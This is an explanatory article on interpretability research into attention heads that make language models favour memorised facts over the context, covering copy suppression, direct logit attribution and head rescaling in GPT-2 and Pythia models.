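# Finding and rescaling attention heads that make language models ignore their context

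## How attention heads shape an answer, and what it means to ignore the context

A large language model can draw an answer from its parametric memory or from its context. Parametric memory is the information stored in the model's weights during training. The context is the text of the prompt, including any documents that a search program has added to it. Engineers add documents this way, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so that a model can answer from material newer or more specialised than its training data. Memory and context sometimes support different answers, which researchers call a knowledge conflict.

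*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tests models with prompts that contradict facts they have memorised. For example, a prompt states that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. A model that follows the prompt answers London, but quite often the model gives the memorised answer, Warsaw. This is partly due to attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words of the prompt to later ones. Memory heads raise the score of the memorised answer over the answer in the context, and context heads do the opposite. Researchers can often change the model's answer by removing a head or multiplying its output by some number.

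### From a prompt to a score for every word

The model cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Pythia-1.4b, one of the models in the capital-city experiments, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all. Heads and MLPs add to a token's vector without overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the original plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

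What a head adds at token *i* follows from a short formula:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at token *j*, which is either token *i* or an earlier token. The matrix $W_V$ extracts some of the information in $x_j$ to produce that token's value vector. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much of that value vector the head uses. The head computes these weights by matching a "query" from token *i* against a "key" from each token *j*, and they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The matrix $W_O$, the head's own slice of the layer's output matrix, then turns the weighted average into a vector of the right size to add to the stream. Programmers usually write a whole attention layer with one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one slice per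 head gives exactly the same total, so it makes sense to talk about the output of a single head.

The model predicts the next word from the last token of the Poland prompt, so that token matters most. One head might put most of its weight on "London" and copy it forward. Another might put its weight on "Poland" and produce output that favours "Warsaw". In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of how a head can get "Warsaw" from "Poland". They experimented on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1,200 heads. Switching off MLPs did the most damage in early layers, while switching off attention at the last token did the most damage in middle and late layers. They interpret this to mean that early MLPs add facts about the country to its vector, and late heads retrieve the capital from that vector.

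To choose a word, the model holds one vector $u_w$ for every token *w* in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of $u_w$ with the final residual stream at the last token, and the result is that word's logit, a raw score. A softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Since the final residual stream is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too:

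$$\text{logit}(w) \approx u_w \cdot x^0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_w \cdot h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} u_w \cdot m$$

Here $x^0$ is the original vector of the last token and each *m* is the output of one MLP. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the sum with one term per attention layer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the sum further into one term per head and source token, so we can measure how much the word "London" contributed to its own logit through one head.

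A single logit means little on its own, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). So researchers usually look at the logit difference, which here is Warsaw's logit minus London's.

### Turning one head up and down

Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "Warsaw" and nothing to that of "London", while all the other components together add 2 more to "London" than to "Warsaw". The logit of "Warsaw" is then 3 − 2 = 1 higher than that of "London", so the model answers "Warsaw". If we multiply the head's output by a rescaling coefficient α, this difference becomes 3α − 2.

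| Coefficient α | Head adds to "Warsaw" | Warsaw minus London | Winner | Probability of Warsaw, if only these two compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 | Warsaw | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | London | 38% |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | London | 12% |
| −0.7 | −2.1 | −4.1 | London | 2% |

The answer flips at α = 2/3, so in this case there is no need to remove the head entirely. A negative coefficient does more than remove the head, because it makes the head count against the answer it used to support. That is unnecessary here, but it would be necessary if the other components had favoured "Warsaw" by 1. Removing the head would then still leave "Warsaw" ahead, and only a coefficient below −1/3 would change the answer to "London". In practice, a coefficient of −0.7 worked best for one memory head in Pythia-1.4b.

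Real models do not follow this arithmetic exactly, partly because of normalisation. Before each layer, and again before the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that shrinking one component also shrinks the divisor, which enlarges the contributions of all the others. If removing the head cut the final divisor by a tenth, London's lead of 2 would become about 2.2. The final normalisation can hardly change the winner by itself, because it scales all the logits by the same factor. Earlier normalisations matter more because they change what later layers receive.

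Those later layers are the bigger complication, because the sum treats every other contribution as fixed, yet any component above the head reads a stream that the head has changed. Some components even erase what earlier ones wrote by reading it and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a case in a small four-layer transformer. Suppose the toy example includes a later component that always cancels half of what the head writes. The head still adds 3, and everything else favours "London" by 0.5, so with nothing altered the total is 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, as before. At α = 0.5, the total is 1.5 − 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, so the model answers "Warsaw", although the simple sum predicted "London".

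*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares the two effects in GPT-2 small. When certain heads are removed, some "backup" heads contribute more. With the normalisation divisors frozen at their original values, the known backups still showed about 81% of this growth. In that one small model, then, most of the reaction came from heads computing something different rather than from normalisation.

### Removing a head, rescaling it, redirecting it

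Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, which is the same as setting α to 0. This is simple, but part of a head's output may be much the same on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that constant part. Removing it can put the model in a state unlike those that occurred in training. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and discards what was specific to the prompt. If the toy head adds 0.4 to "Warsaw" on average over prompts about many countries, mean ablation leaves a difference of 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, against −2 for zero ablation. The result depends on which prompts are averaged.

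Output rescaling multiplies the head's output by α. A value between 0 and 1 weakens the head, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses it. Yu and colleagues multiply the head's value vectors instead, which is equivalent because a constant applied to every value vector factors out of the sum and $W_O$ in the formula. Researchers apply these operations while the model runs, without changing its weights, and can switch them off again.

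Changing where a head reads from is different from rescaling its output. Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention weights, which select the source tokens, are separable from the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what the head takes from those tokens and what it writes. Say a head puts 0.6 of its weight on "Poland" and 0.3 on "London". Rescaling its output by 0.5 halves what it brings from both, so the balance between them stays the same. Only a change to the attention weights can shift that balance. Jin and colleagues made such a change in GPT-2 XL by setting the weights from the last token to chosen words to zero. When the model had answered from memory, cutting the link to the false city made the memorised answer more probable, and cutting the link to the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. Rescaling a head that reads both words by a single coefficient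 could not have separated these effects.

### Three different failures

"Ignoring the context" covers more than one problem. The Poland example shows a knowledge conflict, in which the model has memorised one answer, the prompt supplies another, and the model gives the memorised one.

A model can also fail to use a passage that answers the question even when it has nothing in memory about the question to conflict with it. The best-known form of this failure is called "lost in the middle", because models did worse when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near either end. For GPT-3.5 the loss could exceed 20 points. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models, moving the relevant document among twenty positions. In English, GPT-5.2's score varied by only 2.1 points between its best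 and worst positions, while the small Qwen3-1.7B's varied by 6.8. They chose the other nineteen documents at random, which made them easier to dismiss than the related but unhelpful documents a real search returns, so the improvement may look somewhat larger than it is.

Some models still have this problem. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) put the task itself, a school mathematics problem, in the middle of a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of the problems in that position, and a Qwen model solved 4%. Repeating the problem at the end of the prompt brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their scores when the problem appeared only at the end.

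The reverse error is to follow a distractor, a piece of irrelevant or false context that draws the model away from the right answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces some wrong answers to passages that match the question only on the surface. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested false passages, generating one that supported a wrong answer for each of 3,629 questions about dated news events. The prompt said that the passage might be incorrect and instructed the model to give the answer it believed if there was a conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the passage's wrong answer 42.7% of the time for events from before its training data ended and 92.0% of the time for later events. Making a model rely more on its context can fix the other two failures but make this one worse.

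This is also why a model is sometimes right to ignore the context. It should disregard a false passage when it has good grounds to know better, for example if the passage names a city other than Warsaw as the capital of Poland. It should also disregard a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has put in a document to steer the model. It should follow the context when its memory is out of date, or when the user has set up a fiction or a hypothetical case. The choice is hard when the model has nothing to check the passage against. GPT-5.1's 92.0% comes from questions about events that the models in that study knew very little about. Without a passage, they answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of those questions correctly. Believing a plausible news report is not foolish under those conditions, even though it leads to the wrong answer.

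Benchmarks define the correct answer in opposite ways when a passage contradicts the facts. Lai and Huang count the true answer as correct whatever the passage contains. They contrast this with the counterfactual task in FaithEval, an earlier benchmark that rewards a model for following the passage instead. "Warsaw" would be correct under one scheme and wrong under the other.

### Counting the answers

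Most experiments on conflicts report two numbers, the share of memory answers and the share of context answers. Yu and colleagues obtain them by checking whether "Warsaw" or "London" appears in the sentence the model generates. The shares need not add up to 100%, because some outputs contain neither answer, such as Pythia-1.4b's "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The memory share can therefore fall without the context share rising, as happens when an intervention simply breaks the model. Searching for names is also unreliable for outputs like "Warsaw, not London", which contains both.

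The usual measure for ordinary question answering is exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to a reference answer, generally ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It is quick to compute, but it counts a correct answer inside a longer sentence as wrong. Many recent studies instead use another language model as the judge. Lai and Huang's judge sorts each output into one of four groups: the correct answer, the planted answer, an abstention, or some other error. Abstentions should have their own group because declining to answer is less harmful than inventing something.

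When Lai and Huang gave GPT-5.1 a true passage, it correctly answered 92.3% of questions about older events and 86.9% of those about newer ones. The rest were wrong answers or abstentions. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told the model to verify the passage first and abstain if it seemed unreliable, accuracy on the older events fell to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained more often.

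*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reports errors and refusals separately for the slightly older GPT-5. When the five documents in the prompt included every one it needed, the model answered correctly 82.7% of the time, answered wrongly 15.5% of the time and declined to answer 1.8% of the time. The error rate probably overstates how often the model missed evidence, because about a fifth of the benchmark's questions have a false premise that the model has to spot and reject, and GPT-5 did so only about half the time.

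Smaller models do far worse. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model questions it could not answer alone, along with the passage containing each answer. The model got an exact match on 14.6% of them, or about 21% ignoring formatting errors. In 61% of its failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Experiments on attention heads need access to a model's internals, and those by Yu and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Models of this size still often ignore the context.

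## What suppressing heads compute

A head can switch the model's answer from "London" to "Warsaw" by lowering the logit of "London" until "Warsaw" has the higher logit, so it doesn't need to carry any information about Poland. The best-understood way is copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that other parts of the model are about to repeat from the prompt. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero.

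### Copy suppression, step by step

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but components in earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. They add this prediction to the residual stream at the last token, "and", where L10H7 computes its query. The query matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends to that token. Its value and output matrices then turn "love" into a vector that lowers the logit of "love", and the model predicts "war" instead. When the researchers removed the head, GPT-2 small continued with "love and love".

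The head does not raise "war" at any point. It also has little to do when nothing earlier has predicted a repeated word.

McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the head's weights, without running the model on any text. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query built from the prediction of the token matched that token's own key better than any other. For 84.7%, the token was among the ten, out of about 50,000, whose logits fell most when the head attended to it. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the head also lowers the logits of words closely related to the one it attends to, so "prisons" earlier in a sentence reduces the logit of "prison" later.

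To find out how much of the head's work this accounts for, they stripped the head down to copy suppression alone. They kept only what it brought from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point. Of this, they kept only the part that lowered the score of the token it came from. They then used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to compare the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

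$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 0.769$$

Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text when measured with KL divergence, which gives little weight to words that were unlikely to begin with. The share is 45% when measured by absolute changes in the loss. Parts of the same test also recovered more than half the effect of many other late heads, which makes the 76.9% less striking.

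The attention step is the least well understood. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing recovered just 25% of the head's effect when they let the query contain only the directions of the predicted words, and 61% after adding related words and a fitted correction for each token. The query must therefore contain something else that matters. They call this gap the project's main limitation, and report finding no head in larger models that fits the description as cleanly as L10H7.

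### Why suppressing a copied word lowers the loss

Training reduces the loss, which for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "love" and "war" are the only candidates, and copying has put "love" 4 logits above "war". "Love" then has a probability of 98.2%. If a suppressing head lowers the logit for "love" by 2, the probability drops to 88.1%.

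This raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.127 when "love" is the right word and lowers it from 4.018 to 2.127 when "war" is. Because the decrease is so much larger than the increase, the head lowers the average loss whenever the copied word is wrong more than about 5.4% of the time. Extra confidence in a word that is already near-certain barely lowers the loss if the word is right and raises it a lot if the word is wrong.

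L10H7 behaves as this account predicts. It spreads the model's probability over more words and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads in GPT-2 small do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues do not conclude that the head formed for this reason. It may instead have formed to correct early heads that copy too readily, or to offset GPT-2's built-in tendency to repeat the current word. GPT-2 has this tendency because it uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the end. The tendency cannot be the whole explanation, since they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

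### Recall and dilution

The memory heads that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b also favour "Warsaw" over "London", but a head can do that by raising "Warsaw" rather than lowering "London". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied how heads help to retrieve a stored fact, using 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" in GPT-2 small. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, contributed most to the right answer. Both attend mainly to the country and carry its name to the last token. L9H8 can also convert some countries into their capitals by itself, even from the country's vector before any layer has processed it. Most of the conversion happens in the MLP of layer 10, which turns the residual stream away from the country's name and towards the capital's.

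Removing a recall head lowers the logit for "Warsaw", and removing a suppressing head raises the logit for "London". Both changes shrink Warsaw's lead, so researchers have to look at each logit separately to distinguish the two kinds of head.

Lv and colleagues also describe a mechanism that lowers the probability of every specific answer. In the last layer, most heads attend to the first token of the prompt and add very common tokens, such as "and" and "a", to the prediction. The last MLP pushes the prediction in a similar direction, towards an average of the vocabulary weighted by token frequency. When they blocked the heads' access to the first token and subtracted the MLP's push, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. They interpret the mechanism as protection against overconfidence. Part of the low starting probability is reasonable, though, because "the capital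 of France is" can also continue with "not".

Their prompts contained no false statements, but the same dilution should affect an answer from the context. It would lower the probability of both "London" and "Warsaw", so it could make the model give neither answer. It would not explain why "Warsaw" is more probable than "London".

### Do the heads respond to falsehood or to copying?

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested what L10H7 does in a knowledge conflict. It used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and compared GPT-2 small's scores for "Google" and "Apple". The model preferred the false answer from the prompt in 96% of cases.

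Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of all the head contributions that favoured the fact. Both attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". They give "Apple" less support than the average head in their layers. Removing both heads cut the share of memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the heads by multiplying the attention weight from the last token to "Google" by 5 in each head. They left the other weights unchanged, so this enlarged only one term of the sum that makes up a head's output, rather than scaling the whole output. The share of memorised answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

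These results could mean that the heads suppress an answer because it conflicts with what the model knows, or that they suppress any answer the model is about to copy. Ortu's prompts cannot distinguish between these explanations because every statement in them was false.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the heads respond to falsehood by making the first sentence of the prompt true: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If they did, strengthening them should have done no harm here, but the true answer became less frequent as the multiplier rose. GPT-2 small gave it less than 90% of the time with a multiplier of 5 and less than 70% with a multiplier of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also".

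This is good evidence for general copy suppression. The effect is smaller than with false statements, as expected when memory also supports the copied answer. It is also unlikely to be general damage from changing the model, because strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to 10 mostly left GPT-2's answers to the original prompts unchanged.

Suppression also doesn't determine which answer replaces the copied one. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts. On the rest, it gave the right answer only 23% of the time, and 45% of the time it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. Much of the apparent improvement in factual recall therefore came from prompts in which the model could take the answer from the subject.

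A second reproduction supports the same conclusion. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that strengthening the two heads made memorised answers dominate only for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecommunications. In the other domains, GPT-2 small still mostly copied the false answer. Nearly all the vehicle and computer prompts are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's name.

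Changing the prompt's wording had about as much effect as strengthening the heads. On prompts that GPT-2 small could complete correctly without the false statement, strengthening the heads raised memorised answers from 5% to 46%. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", raised them to 50% without changing the heads, because a question encourages less copying than a repeated sentence. Doing both almost eliminated the false answer, but about a third of the outputs were then neither the false answer nor the memorised one. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact had a much weaker effect, raising memorised answers from 15% to 22%.

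Campregher and colleagues found that the heads' contributions depended far more on the kind of answer, such as a place, a language or an organisation, than on the kind of subject. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favours the copied answer for some kinds of answer and the memorised answer for others. Its average contribution over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

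### Suppression develops after copying

McDougall and colleagues suggested studying models partway through training to see whether suppressing heads appear along with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with three Pythia models, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", but a model that copies the repeated name answers "John".

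Early in training, the models did worse than chance at this. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7% of the sentences. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout this period, so the problem could not be seen from the loss alone.

The researchers traced part of the error to a set of copying heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with no repeated name improved the right name's score relative to the wrong name's in every model. The researchers also fed the heads a different name at the first mention of "John". The heads' output then shifted towards the new name, which shows that they were copying the name at that position.

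At the end of training, they looked for the head whose removal most weakened the preference for the right name. They found L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model. All three attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and lower its logit. At the models' low point, the same heads paid it almost no attention:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
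| Attention to the second "John" at the low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Attention to it at the end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Right name's logit minus wrong name's at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| The same, after transplanting the trained head | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the gap to the end of training that this closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The transplants are the strongest part of the evidence. Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained head's matrices into the early model and changed nothing else. This was enough to make the early model favor the right name on average. The early model must therefore already have produced signals that the trained head could use, and was mainly missing a head that used them.

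This order fits the idea that suppression forms to correct excessive copying, since there is nothing to correct until copying exists. But the order could also come from the training data, and Dahiya and Blondin did not change the data or the development of copying to test either explanation. Their task also involves choosing between two names in the prompt, not between the prompt and a memorised fact.

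### Why the same head can help or harm

In these sentences, suppression helps the model use its context. Both names come from the prompt, and suppressing "John" leaves "Mary" as the answer. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced L8H9's output with an average in the fully trained 160M model, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 78%.

In GPT-2 small, L10H7 does the reverse on the same kind of sentence. Other heads copy the correct name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence. This makes "Mary" the predicted word, so L10H7 lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer. Earlier researchers who studied only such narrow tasks called L10H7 a "negative head" because it seemed to favour wrong answers systematically. McDougall and colleagues showed that it lowers the average loss over ordinary text. It still worsens the prediction at almost as many tokens in that text as it improves.

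Removing L10H7 to make GPT-2 small follow its context will produce more "Google" answers on Ortu's prompts. That is the intended result if the user really wants to redefine who developed the iPhone, but the removal also brings back the repetition "love and love".

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also finds heads that lower particular answers, in prompts that teach a task through a few worked examples. Some heads raise the right answer, and others, called cancellers, lower it. In 20 of 27 cases, the cancellers' effect came mainly from the content of the examples and the question. This only partly resembles copy suppression, because the cancellers paid less attention to the example answers than the heads that raised the right answer did.

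*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a case where the prompt requires a model to lower an answer's probability. Negating a question usually makes its original answer wrong. In Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, the researchers reset the outputs of five heads to their values without the negation. This shifted the balance between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. When they reset only what one of the five, L31H13, brought from the answer's own tokens, the original answer became more probable. Weakening heads like these to make a model follow its documents more closely could make it more likely to overlook a "not".

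## Scoring heads by their direct contribution, and scaling a single head

Even a small model can have hundreds of attention heads, so researchers need a quick way to find the few that push it towards one answer or another. Many start with direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head's output adds to the logits of the competing answers.

### Direct logit attribution

The method treats every head in the same way:

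1. Run the model on a prompt in which memory and context disagree, and save the head's output at the last token.
2. Take the dot product of this output with the vector for the memorised answer, "Warsaw". The result is what the head adds directly to that logit.
3. Do the same for the answer in the context, "London", and subtract the result from the figure for "Warsaw".
4. Average the difference over many prompts.

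The score of a head over *N* prompts is therefore

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h^{(n)} \cdot \left(u_{\text{mem}}^{(n)} - u_{\text{ctx}}^{(n)}\right)$$

where $h^{(n)}$ is the head's output on prompt *n*, and the two *u* vectors belong to that prompt's memorised answer and context answer. A positive score means that the head favours memorised answers on average, and a negative score means that it favours answers from the context. Recall heads and suppressing heads can both have positive scores, so the score alone does not distinguish them.

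The main advantage of scoring heads by their direct contribution is speed. One run per prompt scores every head, while removing the heads of Pythia-1.4b one at a time would take another 384 runs per prompt.

### What the score leaves out

The score treats the divisor in the final normalisation as fixed, although removing a head would change it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small. The researchers subtracted each head's output just before the final normalisation and recorded the change in the correct word's logit. On average, the attribution scores were off by 49% of the true change. The error disappeared when they retrained the model to work without normalisation. In models with normalisation, the error is probably smaller for the difference between two logits, because they share a divisor.

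Effects that pass through later layers are a more serious omission. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. The study's highest-scoring head, in Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, appeared to add 2.89 logits to the wrong sign's lead in one type of problem, but removing it cut the lead by only 0.46, and a repeat of the test found no effect. In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, the late heads scored almost zero, yet on integration problems removing one of them lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.01 and removing another raised it by 1.36. These heads worked through later MLPs. On new problems, their effects were less than half as large.

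Later components can reverse the sign of a head's contribution, as *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the head is responding to the prompt. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, a first-layer head kept its high score on some prompts when the researchers fed the head unrelated text.

Scores can also overstate the importance of late layers, which have fewer components between them and the logits. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of one model's layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. Other models did not always show this gap.

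The method is more reliable for factual recall. *InversionView* (2024) found that the information late heads carry in such tasks is often visible in their direct contributions, and concluded that earlier results based on the score were generally reliable for these tasks. Even so, the method works best for shortlisting heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used it to cut the 384 heads of Pythia-410M to 192, then intervened on those one at a time to reach 48. Finally, they searched for sets of at most 12 heads that had a large effect when changed together.

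### How training data affects the conflict

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick used direct logit attribution to find the attention heads that contribute to answers such as "Warsaw" and "London". They first measured when models ignore the prompt. They combined 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts, and counted how often each name appears in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents used to train the Pythia models.

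Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the training data. It was also less likely to repeat another country's capital from the prompt if that city was common, such as "Beijing", than if it was rare, such as "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, gave the memorised answer more often, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

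Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated these behavioural tests on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, and 17 of the 31 showed a clear effect of the country's frequency. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not, possibly because they trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia and so learned even rare capitals well. The frequency measure could also explain this result, because the researchers used general word counts instead of counts from each model's training data.

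The wording of the question mattered far more. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised capital when asked the original question. It gave the memorised capital 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. The balance between memorised and in-context answers, which Yu and colleagues tried to change by scaling a single head, therefore depends heavily on how their prompt is worded.

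### Choosing a memory head and a context head

To find the heads in Pythia-1.4b, they took 100 prompts the model had answered from memory and 100 it had answered from the context, each set drawn equally from ten frequency groups. They scored every head in batches of five prompts. Many heads changed roles from batch to batch, but a few consistently favoured one kind of answer.

The scores only produced a list of candidates. The researchers then multiplied each candidate's value vectors by a range of coefficients on the same 200 prompts, and kept the head and coefficient that changed the most answers in the intended direction. This gave them memory head 15.7 (head 7 in layer 15) and context head 19.14. The paper is inconsistent about the context head's number, since a table lists it as 19.12 and the analysis of its weights refers to 19.4.

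The best coefficient for the memory head was −0.7. It switched 86% of the 100 memory answers to the city in the prompt. Applying it to all 62,992 prompts raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract) and reduced memory answers from 43% to 4%. The effect of frequency also disappeared, so the model accepted a false capital about as readily for a common country as for a rare one.

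Context answers rose by 60 points while memory answers fell by 39, so about a third of the gain came from a drop in outputs that named neither city. Many of those outputs had just repeated the country's name.

The intervention also changed the wording of the answers. Before it, 7,961 outputs began with "The capital of [country] is", the same way the false statement in the prompt begins. Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of those then named the city from the prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that weakening the memory head makes the model copy the prompt more, which would mean the head affects more than the choice between two cities, but they did not test this explanation.

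Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the false capital twice made Pythia models of every size give it a higher probability than the true capital on 85% to 97% of prompts. This comparison ignores all other answers, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 86.2%.

### Why −0.7 is more than removal

At a coefficient of −0.7, the head subtracts 0.7 times its usual vector from the residual stream instead of adding the whole vector. This changes the residual stream by −1.7 times the vector, while removing the head would change it by only −1 times the vector.

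The experiment does not show that the head was necessary for the memorised answer. The other components may have favoured "Warsaw" even without the head, in which case reversing it worked by outweighing them.

The switch to "London" is good evidence that head 15.7 can control the answer, but it does not show that the head's normal activity alone made the model ignore the prompt. A coefficient of 0 is a better test of that, as is path patching, which swaps in the head's output from a different prompt. The results for all 62,992 prompts are for a coefficient of −0.7, so they don't show how many answers would have changed if the researchers had removed the head instead of reversing its output. The reversals were even stronger in other models, with coefficients of −2.8 for the memory head in Pythia-2.8b and −6.8 for the one in GPT-2 XL.

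With a different sample of prompts, Yu and colleagues found a second head, 11.11. Multiplying it by −0.7 had a similar effect to scaling head 15.7.

### Weaker results, and failure on other facts

Strengthening the context head was a much less effective way to make the model follow the prompt. Context answers rose by 12 points while memory answers fell by about 20, so outputs with neither answer became more common. The intervention worked least well when the city in the prompt appeared often in the training data.

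Getting the model to answer from memory was even harder. Strengthening head 15.7 raised memory answers from 43% to only about 50%, and weakening the context head gave a similarly small gain. Yu and colleagues point out that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge, so changing attention alone may not be enough. Strengthening a head that carries a fact cannot help much if the fact is weak or missing in the head's input.

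The weights of head 15.7 suggest a narrower role than its name implies. The researchers split the product of its output and value matrices, $W_O W_V$, into 64 directions, ordered by strength, and looked up the words that each direction raises most. One direction raised "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples", another raised "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and many others were also geographical. The context head's directions had no such theme. Head 15.7 therefore seems to supply information about places rather than memorised facts in general. Head 11.11 had no clear theme either, so two heads that give similar results under an intervention may not carry the same kind of information.

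A test on other facts supports the narrower reading. Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and coefficients to CounterFact, a dataset that includes products, names and dates. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. A typical prompt contains the false statement that Google developed the Apple A5 chip, followed by a question about who created it. Reversing the memory head, which had added 60 points on capitals, did not make the model follow these statements. Memory answers and context answers both fell, and invalid answers increased.

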